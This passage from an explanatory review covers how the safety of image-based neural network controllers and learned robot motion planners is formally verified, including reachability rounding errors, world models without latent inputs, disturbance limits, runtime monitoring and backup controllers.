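*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) tightens this kind of proof. The original method bounds the steering angle over a whole cell, then pairs every angle within those bounds with every state in the cell, including pairs that cannot occur. It also rounds the result up to whole cells after every step. The new method tracks which steering angle goes with which state and analyses several steps together before rounding. On the taxiing problem, this shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240.

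Rounding can make a safety proof fail even when the system is obviously safe. In the second problem, a car has to brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle up to 60 metres away. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car in the slowest and most distant cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. If it starts at the edge of its cell closest to the stopped vehicle, it can cross into the next cell, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable. This repeats at each step, and after 99 steps the computed set extends all the way to the stopped vehicle, even though the car could have moved at most 1.5 metres.

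Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe when they analyzed one step at a time. They proved 384 safe by analyzing two steps together, and 2,669 by analyzing three. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted only every 0.2 seconds, 3.5% of cells remained undecided, because the car moved further between roundings. This slower controller was much easier to prove safe but slightly less safe in simulation, with 4.4% more unsafe cells.

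Latent inputs also loosen the bounds. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that latent inputs have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to consider many images that the camera would never produce. They replace the GAN with a model that has no latents and generates exactly one image for each state. Across four control problems, this model's images were closer to the real ones than the GAN's, and the computed ranges for the STL robustness value were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

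Some of this gain comes from a narrower guarantee. Because each state has only one image, the proof cannot cover the same position in both sun and shade. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not handle cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting well.

They also improved how the verifier divides start states. In one problem, the controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. The first image doesn't show the cart's speed, but later images depend on it, so splitting cells by speed can tighten the bounds. Their method simulates the two halves of each possible split and favors the split that changes the controller's actions most. Within 800 seconds, this left 8.2% of start states undecided, compared with 21.9% when splitting every coordinate. On a braking problem, 55.6% remained undecided. Decided cells include those that the verifier proved unsafe.

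Such a proof would extend to the real camera if the controller's commands for real and generated images differed by only a limited amount. In the robot-on-a-line example, suppose this difference added at most 0.05 metres of error per step. The long-run error would then be at most (0.1 + 0.05)/0.5 = 0.3 metres instead of 0.2. But the limit has to hold for every real image, and Geng and colleagues measured only the average difference in commands on test images. They leave a statistical bound on the difference between real and simulated trajectories to future work.

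### When the robot or the world differs from the model

The simplest protection against a wrong model is to assume a larger disturbance limit. In the same example, if the wind can push the robot by 0.3 metres per step instead of 0.1, the long-run error can reach 0.6 metres. A plan with 0.4 metres of clearance is then unsafe, even though its proof was correct for the model. The developer could assume 0.3 metres in the proof, but the proof could then fail for plans that pass through doorways narrower than 1.2 metres.

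Nath and colleagues assume that the disturbance limits are known, and mention that one could estimate them from data. An estimated limit is only as reliable as the data, so a guarantee that uses one no longer rests on proof alone. When the equations of motion are themselves a trained network, the limits also have to cover that network's errors. In the planar quadcopter tests, the limits were 0.25 with the known equations and only 0.01 with the learned ones, which left much less room for error.

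The form of the uncertainty matters as well as its size. Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, model errors and disturbances by a box around the robot's initial state. The box covers errors in the robot's estimate of where it is, but it may not cover a model that is slightly wrong at every step, because those errors can accumulate until the robot replans with a new box.

A robot can monitor some of these assumptions while it moves. It can compare its measured state with the stored reachable set for that step. If the state lies outside that set, either the measurement or one of the assumptions is wrong. It can also compare each movement with the model's prediction. In the example, an unexplained push of 0.15 metres exceeds the 0.1-metre limit, even if the robot is still well inside its reachable set. The second check therefore gives an earlier warning, but neither check can show that the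 next push will stay within the limit.

After a warning, the robot needs a safe action. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* describes designs in which an independent module checks a learned planner's proposals and blocks unsafe ones. Another approach keeps a fallback available at all times. For example, gatekeeper, a 2024 method, commits to a new plan only if the robot can follow it for a while and then switch to a backup controller that keeps it safe. Otherwise the robot continues with the last plan that passed this test.

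A backup controller may depend on the same assumptions as the plan it replaces. If a wet floor halves the braking deceleration of the robot from the first example, its stopping distance at 4 metres per second grows from 4 metres to 8. A plan that always leaves 5 metres for an emergency stop would then no longer be safe. The backup controller therefore needs its own margin for conditions worse than those assumed in the main proof.

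Changes in the planner are much less of a problem. Nath and colleagues trained their tracking controller on plans from one kind of generative model, then used it without retraining on plans from Gemini. If the controller had tracked these unfamiliar plans badly, the verifier would have computed large reachable sets and rejected the plans. In the two hardware demonstrations, the real robot stayed inside its computed sets. These two runs are consistent with the disturbance limits, but they are weak evidence that the limits will hold on another floor or with a worn motor.
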